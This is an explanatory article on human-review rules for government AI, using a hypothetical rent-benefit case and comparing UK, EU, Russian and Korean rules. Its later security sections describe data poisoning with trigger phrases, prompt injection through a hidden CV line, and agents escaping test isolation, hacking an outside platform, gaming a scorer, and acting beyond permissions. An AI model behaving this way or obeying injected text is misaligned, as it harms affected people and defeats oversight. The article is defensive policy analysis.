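# Limits on automation and requirements for human decision in government AI systems

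## What does it mean to limit what an AI system may decide for a government?

Public bodies use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a visa, a licence or a tax demand. Some systems only apply rules that officials wrote. Others use a trained model, a program that has learned from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Limits on automation are rules that determine which outcomes a system may produce by itself and which need a person. Security authorities set these limits in handbooks for government systems, legislatures in data-protection law, and ministries in their own policies.

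The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, illustrates the difference between a rule and a judgement in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A business that accepts only certain payment cards has decided in advance, and its system applies that rule. A lettings platform that analyses people's rental history, payments and behaviour to judge whether they may rent a property makes a decision about each person. Officials can read a rule and know what it will do, but a model makes some errors even when it is working normally. The ICO notes in *What is ADM?* (2026) that predictions about people always carry a margin of error, and that a fault in an automated process can quickly affect many people.

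### A suspension in six stages

A hypothetical agency handles 10,000 benefit cases a month with a model that is wrong in 2% of them, which means 200 wrong results a month, or 2,400 a year. In one of these cases, a payroll record suggests that a woman who receives help with her rent now earns too much to qualify. The agency may suspend her payments.

| Stage | What happens in her case | What a person can do there |
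|---|---|---|
| Data | The agency's database receives the payroll record and matches it to her file | Enter or correct facts |
| Model score | The model turns the file into a number, here 0.91, the estimated probability that she no longer qualifies | Choose and test the model beforehand |
| Recommendation | A rule turns every score above 0.8 into a proposal to suspend | Set the threshold |
| Decision | The agency adopts or rejects the proposal | Consider her case and approve or refuse |
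| Execution | The payment system withholds the next transfer and a letter goes out | Watch the outgoing suspensions, stop or reverse them |
| Appeal | She disputes the suspension | Hear her and decide again |

The *AI subsystem* is the part of a government information system whose output comes from a trained model. Here it includes only the model that produces the 0.91, not the database, the threshold or the officials. If the agency also used a language model to draft the proposal, the AI subsystem would extend into the recommendation stage.

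Automation can also enter before the score is produced. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in *Automated Decision Making* (2025), lists data matching among the ways a system can take part in an administrative decision, alongside summarising a case, recommending an outcome and deciding it. If the match is wrong, an official who sees only a score and an income total may approve a suspension based on the payroll record of another woman with the same name.

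*Automatic decision-making authority* is the set of outcomes an AI subsystem may put into effect without a person's approval. The agency, not the model, determines this authority by how it connects the stages. For example, if a model's score of 0.91 leads to a proposal to suspend a payment, the subsystem has authority to suspend only if the agency sends the proposal straight to the payment system instead of holding it in an official's queue.

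Three terms describe people's role while the system runs. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so an official opens the woman's file and confirms or refuses. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. For example, a supervisor notices a jump in suspensions and halts the batch. In *fully automated mode*, the output takes effect without anyone having considered the case. The Australian government uses nearly the same definitions in *Key terms*, a glossary of AI terms for its agencies, but calls the fully automated mode "human out of the loop".

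The supervisor watches totals and does not read files. If nobody halts the batch, no person has considered this claimant's case, and for the claimant the system ran in fully automated mode with a human on the loop. The ICO's draft guidance on UK law similarly counts a person's involvement only if it comes before the decision reaches the claimant and while someone can still change it. Designing the system, entering the data, and reviewing a decision only when somebody complains do not count. Spot checks do not count either, since they miss some decisions. Of the six places in the table, only the decision stage qualifies.

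Other writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the phrase to any AI system that operates with human feedback or intervention, which would cover the supervisor and perhaps the appeal officer. A supplier's promise of "a human in the loop" may therefore mean very little. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price consider even the usual definition misleading. They want policymakers to regulate the whole system of people and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it.

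### Recommendations that nobody refuses

Suppose the agency has an official make the final decision in each case, and she confirms everything the model proposes. If the model produced 200 wrong results a month before she arrived, the agency will still issue 200 wrong decisions a month, because the score and the threshold still determine every outcome.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), treats a process as in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner, and recommends that bodies whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations presume that the system is deciding. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the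 final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating, though the EDPS doesn't give a rate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a manager clicks the button that rejects a candidate but is only acting on a low automated score.

In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a German company was making a decision when it calculated people's credit scores, because banks using the scores refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. Two weeks later Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied that ruling to a public employment service in *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023). The service's system, AMAS, estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work, and the estimate helped to place people in one of three groups with different access to support. Although an adviser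 made the final choice of group, the Austrian court held that the score could still be an automated decision if it largely determined that choice. The court could not tell whether it did, because the lower court had not established how advisers actually used the score.

The lower court reconsidered the case and ruled for the employment service in September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers retained full authority to override the system, so it did not fall under the European ban. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes the arrangements that persuaded the judges. Advisers interviewed every job seeker first and were trained in what the score left out, such as debts or housing trouble. The software could not overwrite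 their corrections, and offices tracked those corrections so that managers could step in when an adviser routinely accepted the score. The data-protection authority had objected that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations anyway, but the judges saw no sign that these advisers would. However, the judges had evidence only from a pilot, because the planned compulsory use never began. Good instructions are weaker evidence than a record of what advisers do with thousands of scores.

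At the invented agency, the model is right in 98% of cases, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time, while an official who rubber-stamps its proposals would agree every time. If the errors fall at random, the chance that 50 consecutive cases contain none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so an official who has approved 50 proposals in a row may be reviewing them properly. For 300 in a row the chance is about 0.2%, so proper review is hardly a plausible explanation.

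### Capping, monitoring and forbidding

Rules on government AI rely on three controls that people often confuse. A *cap on authority* restricts the outcomes the AI subsystem may put into effect. The invented agency might let it continue payments and request missing documents, but not suspend anyone. The cap protects against a wrong or manipulated output doing more damage than the agency has agreed to risk. Of the 200 monthly errors, it helps only with mistaken suspensions, which an official sees before they reach the claimant. Mistaken continuations take effect without an official seeing them, because the cap allows the subsystem to continue payments.

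*Monitoring of the model* means measuring over time how often its outputs are right and whether incoming cases still resemble those it was trained on. It protects against the model getting worse without anyone noticing. If the tax office changes its payroll records and the error rate doubles to 4%, the agency learns through monitoring that it now has 400 wrong results a month. But monitoring only measures totals, so a model whose error rate stays at 2% will pass every check even though it is wrong about the woman in the example.

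A *ban on full automation* applies to a kind of decision however accurate the model is, unlike a cap, which an agency with a good record can reasonably widen. The ban protects people from losing something important when no human being has considered their case. An official who confirms everything still satisfies the ban on paper, so rules of this kind tend to require *meaningful review* by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* sets out a practical requirement that those responsible for a service should be able to understand the system's outputs, challenge them and override them.

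An agency can have any one of these controls without the others. If it strictly limits what a model may decide but doesn't monitor the model, the proposals that officials receive can get worse over time. Even the best monitoring doesn't give a claimant a person to talk to.

### Protecting the system and protecting the claimant

The limits also come from two kinds of rules with different purposes. Security rules protect the government's systems and, through them, the state. For example, *Composition and content of measures and measures to protect information* (2026), from Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), covers the protection of information in state bodies' systems. It accompanies an order whose full title, as given by ibtrans.ru in *Requirements for protecting information contained in state information systems* (2026), also refers to protecting information.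 Under security rules, an AI subsystem is one more component that can fail or that an attacker can use against its owner.

Administrative and data-protection law starts with the person a decision affects. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies to "significant" decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect. The ICO counts decisions about benefit entitlement among them. If no human is meaningfully involved in such a decision, the agency must tell the claimant about it, let her make representations, give her access to a person and let her contest the outcome. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change in British law as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

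The two families differ in how they treat ordinary failures. Suppose a fraudster tampers with the payroll feed so that the model keeps approving payments to people who do not exist. The treasury loses money and the security officer has an incident to handle, but no genuine claimant has anything to appeal. Now suppose the payroll record is three months out of date. Nobody attacked the system and every component worked as designed, but the woman cannot pay her rent. Her remedy lies in the law on individual rights. Both families may call for an official at the decision stage, either to stop a compromised system or to give the claimant a hearing. An official trained to do the first may be little help with the second.

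British law shows how the purpose can change the test. For most public bodies, a decision is solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved. For the intelligence services, it is "entirely automated" only if the process gave no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an official could have rejected a decision but never looked at it, the decision would count as automated under the ordinary test but not under the intelligence one. Ministers may also declare by regulation that a given arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement, both under the ordinary provisions and under the parallel ones for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

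### Two meanings of "sensitive"

Rules in both families treat "sensitive" matters more strictly, and the word can refer to the data or to the consequences. In Australian privacy law, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman explains, sensitive information includes a person's health, ethnic origin, political opinions, criminal record and biometrics. A *sensitive decision* is one that can seriously affect a person's rights or livelihood, public safety or state security, whatever data went into it. Each government defines such decisions differently. The Ombudsman looks partly at whether officials can undo the harm, and asks for more scrutiny of seriously damaging decisions than of short-lived ones that are easy to reverse. A suspended benefit is hard to place on this scale because the agency can quickly restore the payments but not a tenancy that the claimant has lost in the meantime.

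Sensitive data and sensitive decisions do not always occur together. An agency that uses medical records to choose a larger typeface for its letters handles sensitive data but makes no important decision. In the rent case, the agency makes a sensitive decision using ordinary payroll figures. British data-protection law would now allow the agency to automate that suspension completely, provided it offers the safeguards. If the benefit were for disability and the model used health records, the agency could do so only with the claimant's explicit consent, or where a law or contract called for the decision and a substantial public interest supported it, even though the claimant's loss might be the same. The British government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) bases its advice on the consequences instead. It tells public bodies to avoid fully automated decisions wherever the outcome could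 significantly affect people, and to have a person make the final decision.

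## What do the Russian and Korean security handbooks require?

Russian public bodies get their AI rules from FSTEC, a security agency, which signed Order 117 on 11 April 2025. The order took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced one from 2013. According to ibtrans.ru, it aims to prevent unauthorised access to information in government systems and to stop anyone from extracting, destroying, distorting or blocking that information. One of its two paragraphs on AI goes further than this aim suggests, because it covers unreliable answers, which a model can give even when nobody has interfered with it.

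The old order mainly governed official state information systems. The new one also covers other systems of state bodies, systems of state enterprises and institutions, and municipal systems, according to a comparison of the two orders in *Разработка подхода к автоматизации выбора мер защиты ГИС в переходный период* (Korotkova and Selifanov, 2026). If the invented agency were Russian, it would have to comply even if its benefits model ran in an internal tool. It would also have to protect information specifically where it uses AI. Los's talk on certifying AI, *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ*, describes this protection as mandatory.

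### Paragraphs 60 and 61

Basharin's conference talk on testing the security of AI, *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ*, summarizes paragraphs 60 and 61 in one line each. Paragraph 60 concerns the protection of data, models, parameters and processes, and paragraph 61 concerns statistical criteria and the response to unreliable answers. Basharin mentions no official who must approve a decision, but this is a secondary account by an executive of a security company, and the summaries are too short to include the rules' conditions.

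Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns a file into a score. An intruder who altered them could make the agency's model give low scores to a certain kind of fraudulent claim. The database would look normal, the threshold would still be 0.8, and the agency would pay those claims. Checks on the data alone would miss the change, which is a good reason to protect the model as well.

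FSTEC keeps a database of threats that organisations use to work out what they must defend against. In December 2025 it added AI threats for the first time, as www1.ru (2025) reported. The new entries cover models, training data, retrieval-augmented generation (in which a language model looks up documents before it answers) and LoRA adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adapt a model to a task). The listed attacks include rewriting a model's standing instructions, changing the settings of an AI agent, and sending so many requests that they exhaust its quota.

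"Statistical criteria" could mean many things. Los proposes testing a language model on questions with known answers and calculating a confidence interval for its accuracy. If it answers 90 out of 100 correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 84.1% and 95.9%. His formula needs at least five wrong answers in the sample, so the invented agency, whose model errs in 2% of cases, would have to check about 250 cases. Even if it found five errors, the true number of wrong results could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 370 a month. Whoever chooses the sample size therefore decides how much the model can deteriorate without being noticed.

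The response to an unreliable answer matters just as much. The agency could discard the answer, pass the case to an official, withdraw the model's power to suspend anyone, or switch to *fallback mode*, a reduced or manual way of working for when it can no longer trust the model. Basharin's one line allows any of these, though their effects differ. Withdrawing the power to suspend would be a cap on authority, whereas discarding one bad answer would leave the model able to suspend the next claimant.

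### The methodological document of April 2026

On 12 April 2026 FSTEC issued a methodological document on how organisations are to carry out the order. Korotkova and Selifanov count 18 activities and 96 protective measures in it, with documentation requirements for 15 of the activities and 42 of the measures. Under its opening provisions, the document also applies to organisations that run critical information infrastructure. Basharin cites item 3.18 as the part relevant to AI but does not describe what it requires.

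Lidings' *FSTEC Details Security Measures* (2026), a law firm's summary of the February draft, lists these general principles: minimum access rights, as few interfaces as the system's functions allow, division of the system into segments, and a record of what each "access subject" does. If an agency treats its model as an access subject, minimum rights can indirectly limit what it automates. For example, the model's account could read a claimant's file and write a proposal, but not send anything to the payment system.

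However, the principle of minimum access only removes permissions that a component does not need for its job. If the agency has decided that the model's job is to suspend benefits, the model needs permission to suspend them. The principle prevents a benefits model from reading tax files, but it gives no reason why a person should decide whether to suspend someone's benefits.

Basharin's slides describe a testing methodology, separate from FSTEC's Order 117, that explicitly requires a human in the loop for high-risk actions. Basharin places this requirement among the checks that testers must carry out by hand. The methodology has 117 requirements, which matches the order's number by coincidence. He lists limits on the autonomy of AI agents as an area for future development. The methodology draws on Order 117, but citing its human-in-the-loop rule does not show that the order contains one.

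### Reports, deadlines and penalties

Agencies must first approve their own information protection policies, standards and regulations, according to ibtrans.ru's *Application of new requirements for information protection in state information systems* (2026). Any system they create after 1 March 2026 must follow the new requirements.

FSTEC then supervises agencies largely through reports. According to Korotkova and Selifanov, agencies submit a numerical security score every six months, a rating of the maturity of their processes every two years, and a report on security monitoring every year. An agency that finds a vulnerability missing from FSTEC's database has five working days to report it. Russia's Code of Administrative Offences sets fines for organisations that break information-protection rules.

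That list includes no count of wrong decisions about people, so the invented agency could send every report on time, receive a good score and still produce 200 wrong results a month. The deadlines also concern systems more than claimants. An agency has between 24 hours and four weeks to restore a system after a failure, and one that takes four weeks could miss a monthly rent payment unless staff can make it by hand.

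Los points out another gap in the order. It permits "trusted" AI technologies in security monitoring, but Russia had no register of them when he spoke. He considers certification inevitable but finds it unclear whether it will be voluntary. Demand for such tools is likely to grow, because the rules on automation give agencies a reason to automate some of their own security work. FSTEC's database already held 227 threats and 83,991 vulnerabilities in May 2026. Korotkova and Selifanov argue that specialists cannot work through so many by hand, and they propose software that would select protective measures automatically.

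### Russian rules still in draft

FSTEC has prepared a further order specifically on AI in government systems, due to take effect on 1 March 2027. ComNews' *ФСТЭК ужесточит требования к защите ИИ в госинформационных системах* (2026) reports that the August 2026 draft would require agencies to keep AI models in a separate segment, introduce multi-factor authentication and filter requests. Segmentation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over the model. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, and filters can catch input designed to manipulate the model. These measures make the score of 0.91 harder to tamper with, but none of them requires an official to consider it.

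FSTEC also revised its security requirements for personal data in July 2026 to cover the use of AI, according to CNews' *В России введут требования к защите персональных данных при использовании ИИ* (2026). In October, Antipov's *Дайджест ИБ-регулирования. Июль–сентябрь 2026* (2026) still described FSTEC as preparing a replacement for Order 21, its existing order on personal data.

A broader draft law would also regulate AI outside government. Public consultation on it closed on 15 April 2026. Operators would have to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. The draft also creates a class of trusted models whose security federal bodies would verify. This might eventually supply the register that Los found missing, but verifying a model's security does not determine which decisions an agency should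 give it.

Russian proposals also include a right to a human operator. For the woman whose rent support has stopped, the value of that right would depend on what the operator can do. An operator who can restore the payment while somebody checks the payroll record could prevent an eviction, but one who can only read out the system's reasons would help her little more than a letter explaining them. Even an operator with the power to restore the payment would come in after the suspension, so the right alone would not take the decision out of fully automated mode.

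### The Bank of Russia's human check

The clearest Russian provision on human review is in the Bank of Russia's *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности при разработке и применении*, a set of AI security recommendations for banks, other financial organisations and participants in the payment system. The regulator announced the recommendations on 16 June 2026 in *AI security in finance* (2026), describing them as its first document to systematically set out the risks of adopting AI.

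In item 2.5, the Bank recommends that a person validate the results of AI operations and be able to change them. This applies when the AI carries out the operations automatically, the process is critically important, and the organisation itself has rated the security risk as high. The Bank gives payments and accounting systems as examples.

The Bank defines security risk broadly, to include hallucinations (false but plausible outputs), data drift (a change in the data over time that can make a model less accurate), and models whose behaviour nobody can adequately explain. A bank can therefore rate a system as high-risk without suspecting an attack. The Bank recommends that organisations assessing these risks consider possible violations of people's rights and bad management decisions as well as financial losses. The assessment therefore covers harm to customers, but only as one factor, and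 the bank assesses itself.

Item 2.5 refers to the results of operations that the AI has performed, but it doesn't specify when an employee must check them, or whether she must check every operation or only a sample. There is a human in the loop if she approves each transfer before the money moves. But if she reviews the day's transfers in the evening, the system has already acted alone, and correcting the accounts will not recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn.

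The Bank expressly includes the power to change a result, which is an important part of meaningful review. Item 2.5 does not mention the time or information the employee needs. Elsewhere the Bank recommends protecting the model's output from alteration before it reaches the person who makes the decision. Data-protection rules can easily overlook this precaution, which is useful because even a conscientious reviewer will approve the wrong thing if someone has changed what she sees.

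The Bank also recommends that organisations monitor the model's performance and behaviour, the quality of its data, and shifts in the distribution of inputs and outputs, and that they add measures of their own. At the hypothetical agency, a jump in the share of claimants who score above 0.8 would be a shift in outputs. The recommendation sets no threshold at which someone must act, so the agency could record the jump correctly and continue to suspend people.

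Its suggested log has a similar weakness. It includes each request and output, the time, the user and whether processing succeeded, but not whether a reviewer accepted or changed the result. A bank could use it to reconstruct what its model did on a given day, but not to tell whether the employee in item 2.5 had ever disagreed with the model's output.

None of this limits what the model may decide. The Bank's principle of minimum access applies to users and operating staff, and its limits on the number, frequency and size of requests are meant to prevent overload. A bank could follow both and still let its model approve transfers of any amount. The Bank also words its measures as recommendations, so a bank could ignore the whole document more easily than a state body could ignore Order 117.

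### Korea's guidebook and AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Intelligence Service distributed an AI security guidebook in December 2025. The science ministry published a separate document, "AI Security Guidance", in the same month. MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025) describes the ministry's document, which is for AI model developers, service providers and users. A rule in that document does not show that the intelligence service has given public bodies the same rule. Only the guidebook's text can show whether it limits automatic decisions, requires monitoring or reserves some decisions for people.

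The AI Basic Act, by contrast, is binding legislation. It took effect on 22 January 2026 (Rakhmetov, 2026, *AI Cybersecurity. P. 3*). The Act has special rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The list includes decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for a public service, so it covers decisions like the invented agency's on rent support.

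The Act requires companies and other operators that provide high-impact AI to manage its risks, protect users, keep records and, as far as is technically possible, explain its results. They must also arrange for human supervision, and a human on the loop might satisfy this requirement. The Act does not ban high-impact automation. Its fines reach 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing them.

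The duties apply to those who develop AI or offer products and services that use it. This description fits a company that sells a scoring system better than an agency that uses one internally to decide claims. Such an agency would need to know whether it counts as an operator or whether the duties apply only to its supplier.

The Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. A model that only analyses military intelligence could therefore be exempt, while one that the immigration service also used for ordinary visas would have a much weaker claim to exemption. Exempt systems do not have to meet any of the Act's requirements, including human supervision, even though decisions about state security are among the most sensitive a government makes. Any protection has to come from other laws and from security rules such as the intelligence service's.

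### Controls and undefined terms

Only the Bank of Russia's text expressly recommends both monitoring a model and having a person check individual results, and its recommendations are not binding. The table's entries for the FSTEC documents come from secondary accounts, so the full texts may include controls that the table does not show.

| Text | Cap on authority | Monitoring of the model | Ban on full automation |
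|---|---|---|---|
| Order 117, paragraphs 60–61, in Basharin's summary | Not mentioned | Statistical criteria for unreliable answers | Not mentioned |
| Draft of the April 2026 document, in Lidings' summary | Possible indirectly, through minimum access rights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Draft order for 2027, in ComNews' summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Recommendations of the Bank of Russia | Not for the model | Recommended | No ban, but human validation of some high-risk operations |
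| Korean AI Basic Act | No general cap | Risk management for high-impact AI | No ban, but human supervision of high-impact AI |

The Bank of Russia defines its technical terms fairly precisely but leaves organisations to interpret the terms that determine when a person must step in. It defines data drift, hallucinations, poisoned data and two ways of slipping malicious instructions to a model, and it takes its definitions of reliability, explainability and predictability from a national standard. It does not define "critically important process", "validation" or "high risk", although for risk it refers organisations to a list of factors in its 2025 code of ethics.

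Suppose the invented agency adopted item 2.5 voluntarily. A payment to a fraudster would clearly be part of a payment process. It is less clear that a suspension would be, because the system withholds money instead of sending it. A security officer might also reasonably rate the risk of a suspension as low, since the treasury loses nothing and staff can resume the payments later. In that case, the agency would have an employee check outgoing payments but let the model stop the woman's rent support on its own.

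## Why do security agencies treat automatic decisions as a security risk?

Security agencies plan for the possibility that an attacker will make a model give wrong answers and that its owner will not notice for some time. The damage done before the owner notices depends on what the model can do without human approval. If a model recommends suspensions, for example, an official who must approve each one can still refuse those based on a manipulated score.

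### How attackers make a model err

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. At the invented agency, a dishonest employee could relabel old case files so that a certain kind of fraudulent claim looks genuine. The model would learn to treat such claims as genuine, and the employee would never need access to the finished system.

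An attacker may need very little data to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every size, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. An agency that checked a few hundred random cases would probably see nothing unusual, because none would contain the phrase.

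This doesn't show that a benefits model is equally easy to poison. Gibberish is much easier to spot than a plausible wrong score, and the agency's model learns from its own files, not from web pages that anyone can edit. However, Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, and again found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though there is less research on how feasible that is.

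An attacker can also manipulate the inputs to a finished model rather than its training. An *adversarial example* is an input modified to make the model misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision systems took for speed-limit signs, and people whose glasses caused a system to misidentify them. A forged payslip can deceive an official as easily as a model, but an adversarial example exploits a peculiarity of the model that a person may not share. In such cases, an official who looks at the file herself is a useful second check.

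Another weakness of language models is that they can treat text in a document as an instruction. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*, or *indirect* prompt injection when the attacker can't access the system directly and plants the text in something it will process. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment tool to approve it. If the invented agency used a language model to read claimants' letters, a claimant could try the same thing.

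David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat the text strictly as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, whether the agency or the claimant wrote it. Developers can make prompt injection harder, but he thinks they may never eliminate it.

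Tests support his caution. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Developers have since released newer models. Even against the most resistant model tested, a group that submits 200 manipulated claims has about a 63% chance that at least one works, if attempts succeed independently of each other.

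### What the model may do alone

David C concludes that designers should assume some prompt injections will succeed. In the worst case, the attacker can use every tool the model can, so he recommends limiting those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

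A claimant can submit documents and ask for a review, but she cannot approve her own claim. Under this rule, a language model that reads her letter couldn't approve the claim either. The rule would prevent language models from automatically approving almost any benefit, since claims consist largely of what claimants send in. An agency that relaxes the rule because it is too strict at least knows which risk it is accepting.

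The Australian, American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies have issued joint guidance on AI agents, which plan and carry out actions using other software. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

One of its hypothetical scenarios describes an organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers, including the power to approve payments. Because the agent is trusted and already has the authority to do these things, its activity looks normal in the logs and the organisation takes longer to notice the attack. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency and a co-author, warns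 in its summary that over-privileged agents "can amplify the impact of a single compromise".

Ireland's cyber security centre, NCSC-IE, applies this reasoning to a public service in *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. In its example, a department builds an assistant to answer several hundred thousand enquiries a year about entitlements and other matters. The design prevents the assistant from determining anyone's eligibility. An attacker who manipulates it might make it give bad advice, and a person could then fail to apply for money she is owed, but the attacker cannot make it stop her payments.

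### Calculating the damage

A simple relation shows how the amount of authority affects the damage:

**wrong final outcomes = cases handled before detection × error rate × share decided automatically**

Suppose an attacker manipulates the invented agency's model, raising its error rate from 2% to 10%, and nobody notices for half a month. The agency handles 5,000 cases in that time, and the model gets 500 wrong. If the agency automates every decision, all 500 errors take effect. If it automates only 20% of decisions, 100 errors take effect at once and the other 400 go to an official first.

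| Situation | Cases before detection | Wrong results | Take effect at once | Reach an official first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, all decisions automatic | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Attack, all decisions automatic | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Attack, 20% of decisions automatic | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Attack, all decisions automatic, found after three days | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the last two rows, limiting automation to a fifth of cases reduces the immediate damage as much as detecting the attack five times sooner. However, the agency can set the share of automated cases in advance, while detection time depends partly on how well the attacker hides. This is the main security argument for capping the model's authority, provided that something outside the model enforces the cap.

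A cap reduces the number of errors even if nobody ever discovers the attack, but it doesn't eliminate them. Over a year, the agency would make 12,000 wrong decisions with full automation, compared with 2,400 under the cap plus any errors that officials let through. If officials approved half of the 400 wrong proposals in the example, the half-month total would be 300 instead of 100.

Officials can also shorten the attack by noticing it sooner. They see 4,000 cases in half a month, and a careful group would normally reject about 80 proposals. During the attack they would reject about 400, and that increase should prompt someone to investigate the model. Under full automation, the agency might not notice the problem until people appealed, and people who receive money by mistake rarely appeal.

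The relation assumes that errors are spread evenly across all cases, but an attacker would want them to fall in the automated ones. If the attacker can concentrate all 500 errors in the 1,000 cases (20%) decided automatically, they all take effect and the cap prevents none of them. For example, a fraudster seeking payments benefits when a system approves claims automatically and sends only suspensions to an official. The agency therefore needs to consider which outcomes it automates as well as how many.

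### Failures without an attacker

A model can cause the same damage without being attacked. The invented agency's officials make mistakes on different days and for different reasons, but a single model repeats the same mistake in every similar case. If the tax office starts reporting annual income in a field that used to hold monthly income, the model may overestimate thousands of people's incomes twelvefold. Governments have produced errors on this scale in real benefit systems.

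An average error rate can hide this danger. If an agency decides 5,000 cases every half-month and each has an independent 2% chance of error, it can expect about 100 errors per half-month and will nearly always get between 70 and 130. A model that normally makes no errors, but has a 2% chance in any half-month of a fault that makes every result wrong, also averages 100 errors per half-month. With that model, the agency would have no errors for long periods and then 5,000 at once, far more than an appeals office could handle.

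An automated system can repeat an error in many cases before anyone notices it. An official who decides 20 cases a day would need 500 working days to get through 10,000, so a colleague would have time to notice a misunderstanding. A model could reassess all 10,000 overnight and, with an error rate of 10%, produce 1,000 wrong results before anyone arrived at work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in joint guidance that AI agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that one agent may accept another's false output as true.

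Unlike a model that only turns a file into a score, an agent with access to other software may also take actions its owner never wanted in order to complete its task. The joint guidance calls this *specification gaming* and gives the example of an agent that disables security updates because the restarts would reduce a system's uptime.

An AI agent's unexpected actions can affect people other than its user. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) describes a small Australian case in which an assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and not to give them broad decision-making authority. A benefits agent told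 to reduce a backlog could similarly close difficult claims.

More serious incidents happened at AI companies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Anthropic (2026) reported four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking exercises, after a configuration error had connected the exercises to the internet.

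These incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent in a benefits office would misbehave, because the companies had given the models hacking tasks and left out safeguards used in their released products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Anthropic considers its models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, although it judged that they had acted recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

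The incidents show that telling a model about a limit does not enforce it. Anthropic told the models in its test instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open and the models used it. The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Likewise, if the invented agency tells an agent not to suspend anyone but leaves it connected to the payment system, the agent can still suspend people.

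Both companies were slow to detect the incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed a January 2026 incident that the company found only in August. In the same seven months, the hypothetical agency would handle 70,000 cases and, if fully automated with a 10% error rate, make 7,000 wrong decisions.

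An agency might use a second AI system to check the first and detect problems sooner, but both can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the real internet as a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Automatic checks are therefore worth having, but an agency cannot assume that their errors are independent of the model's.

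### The cost of waiting for a person

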